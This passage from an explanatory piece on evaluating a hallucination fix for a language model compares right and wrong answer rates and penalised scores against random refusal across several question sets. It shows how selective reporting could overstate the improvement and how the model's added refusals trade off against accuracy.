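| New birthdays from the same generator | 4 / 88 | 3 / 5 | 0 / 8 |
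| Facts the original model knew | 96 / 3 | 87 / 1 | 85 / 3 |
| General facts, from an outside firm | 44 / 46 | 37 / 24 | 30 / 31 |
| Founding dates of obscure organisations | 10 / 80 | 8 / 50 | 6 / 52 |
| Famous people | 72 / 25 | 68 / 23 | 68 / 23 |
| Users' questions | 85 / 10 | 82 / 7 | 80 / 9 |
| Final test, also users' questions | 84 / 10 | 81 / 8 | 80 / 9 |

If the company published only the birthday result, it could report that hallucinations had fallen by 94 percent. But the repaired model also declines to answer 12 percent of the questions that the original answered correctly, compared with 1 percent for the control.

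On the outside firm's questions, the score rises from 44 − 3 × 46 = −94 to 37 − 3 × 24 = −35. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have raised it to about −64, so roughly half the improvement required no knowledge of which answers were wrong. The other half is good evidence that the model has learned something about its own limits, because it still answered 37 percent of the questions correctly, compared with the 30 percent expected from random refusals.

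The improvement carries over only partly to organisations. Wrong answers fall by 30 points, compared with 83 on birthdays, and the model is barely better than chance at choosing which questions to refuse. Almost any refusal helps on organisations, because nearly all the control's answers are wrong. On famous people, the repaired model does no better than random refusals, yet its score rises slightly, from −3 to −1. This is because the control's answers are right just under 75 percent of the time, and below 75 percent even random refusals improve the score. A company that looked only at the score would have counted this as a small success.

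For users' questions, it is useful to ask what kind of answer the model has stopped giving. If training removes R points of right answers and W points of wrong ones, it is worthwhile for anyone whose threshold is above

R / (R + W)

The repaired model's rates of right and wrong answers both fall by 3 percentage points, so the break-even confidence threshold is 50 percent. Users who would accept a 40 percent chance of a right answer are worse off, while those who want to be 75 percent sure are better off. With the company's penalty for wrong answers, the score rises from 55 to 61.

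The final test shows a smaller gain, from 54 to 57. The gain was likely to shrink somewhat, because the company had used the first set of users' questions to choose between data mixes. Even if the models differ only on questions the repaired one declines to answer, the standard error of the difference is at least 1.4 points, so chance could account for much of the 3-point gain.

By its own rule, the company cannot announce a general repair. It can report that the model invents far fewer birthdays for obscure people and founding dates for obscure organisations, is no better at recognising its errors about famous people, and now declines to answer about one in eight questions it used to get right. That may be a good trade-off for a genealogy service. If the model is meant to be a general assistant, the company should add other kinds of obscure fact and more answerable questions to the training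 data, find another remedy for errors about famous people, and write a new final test before it tries again.
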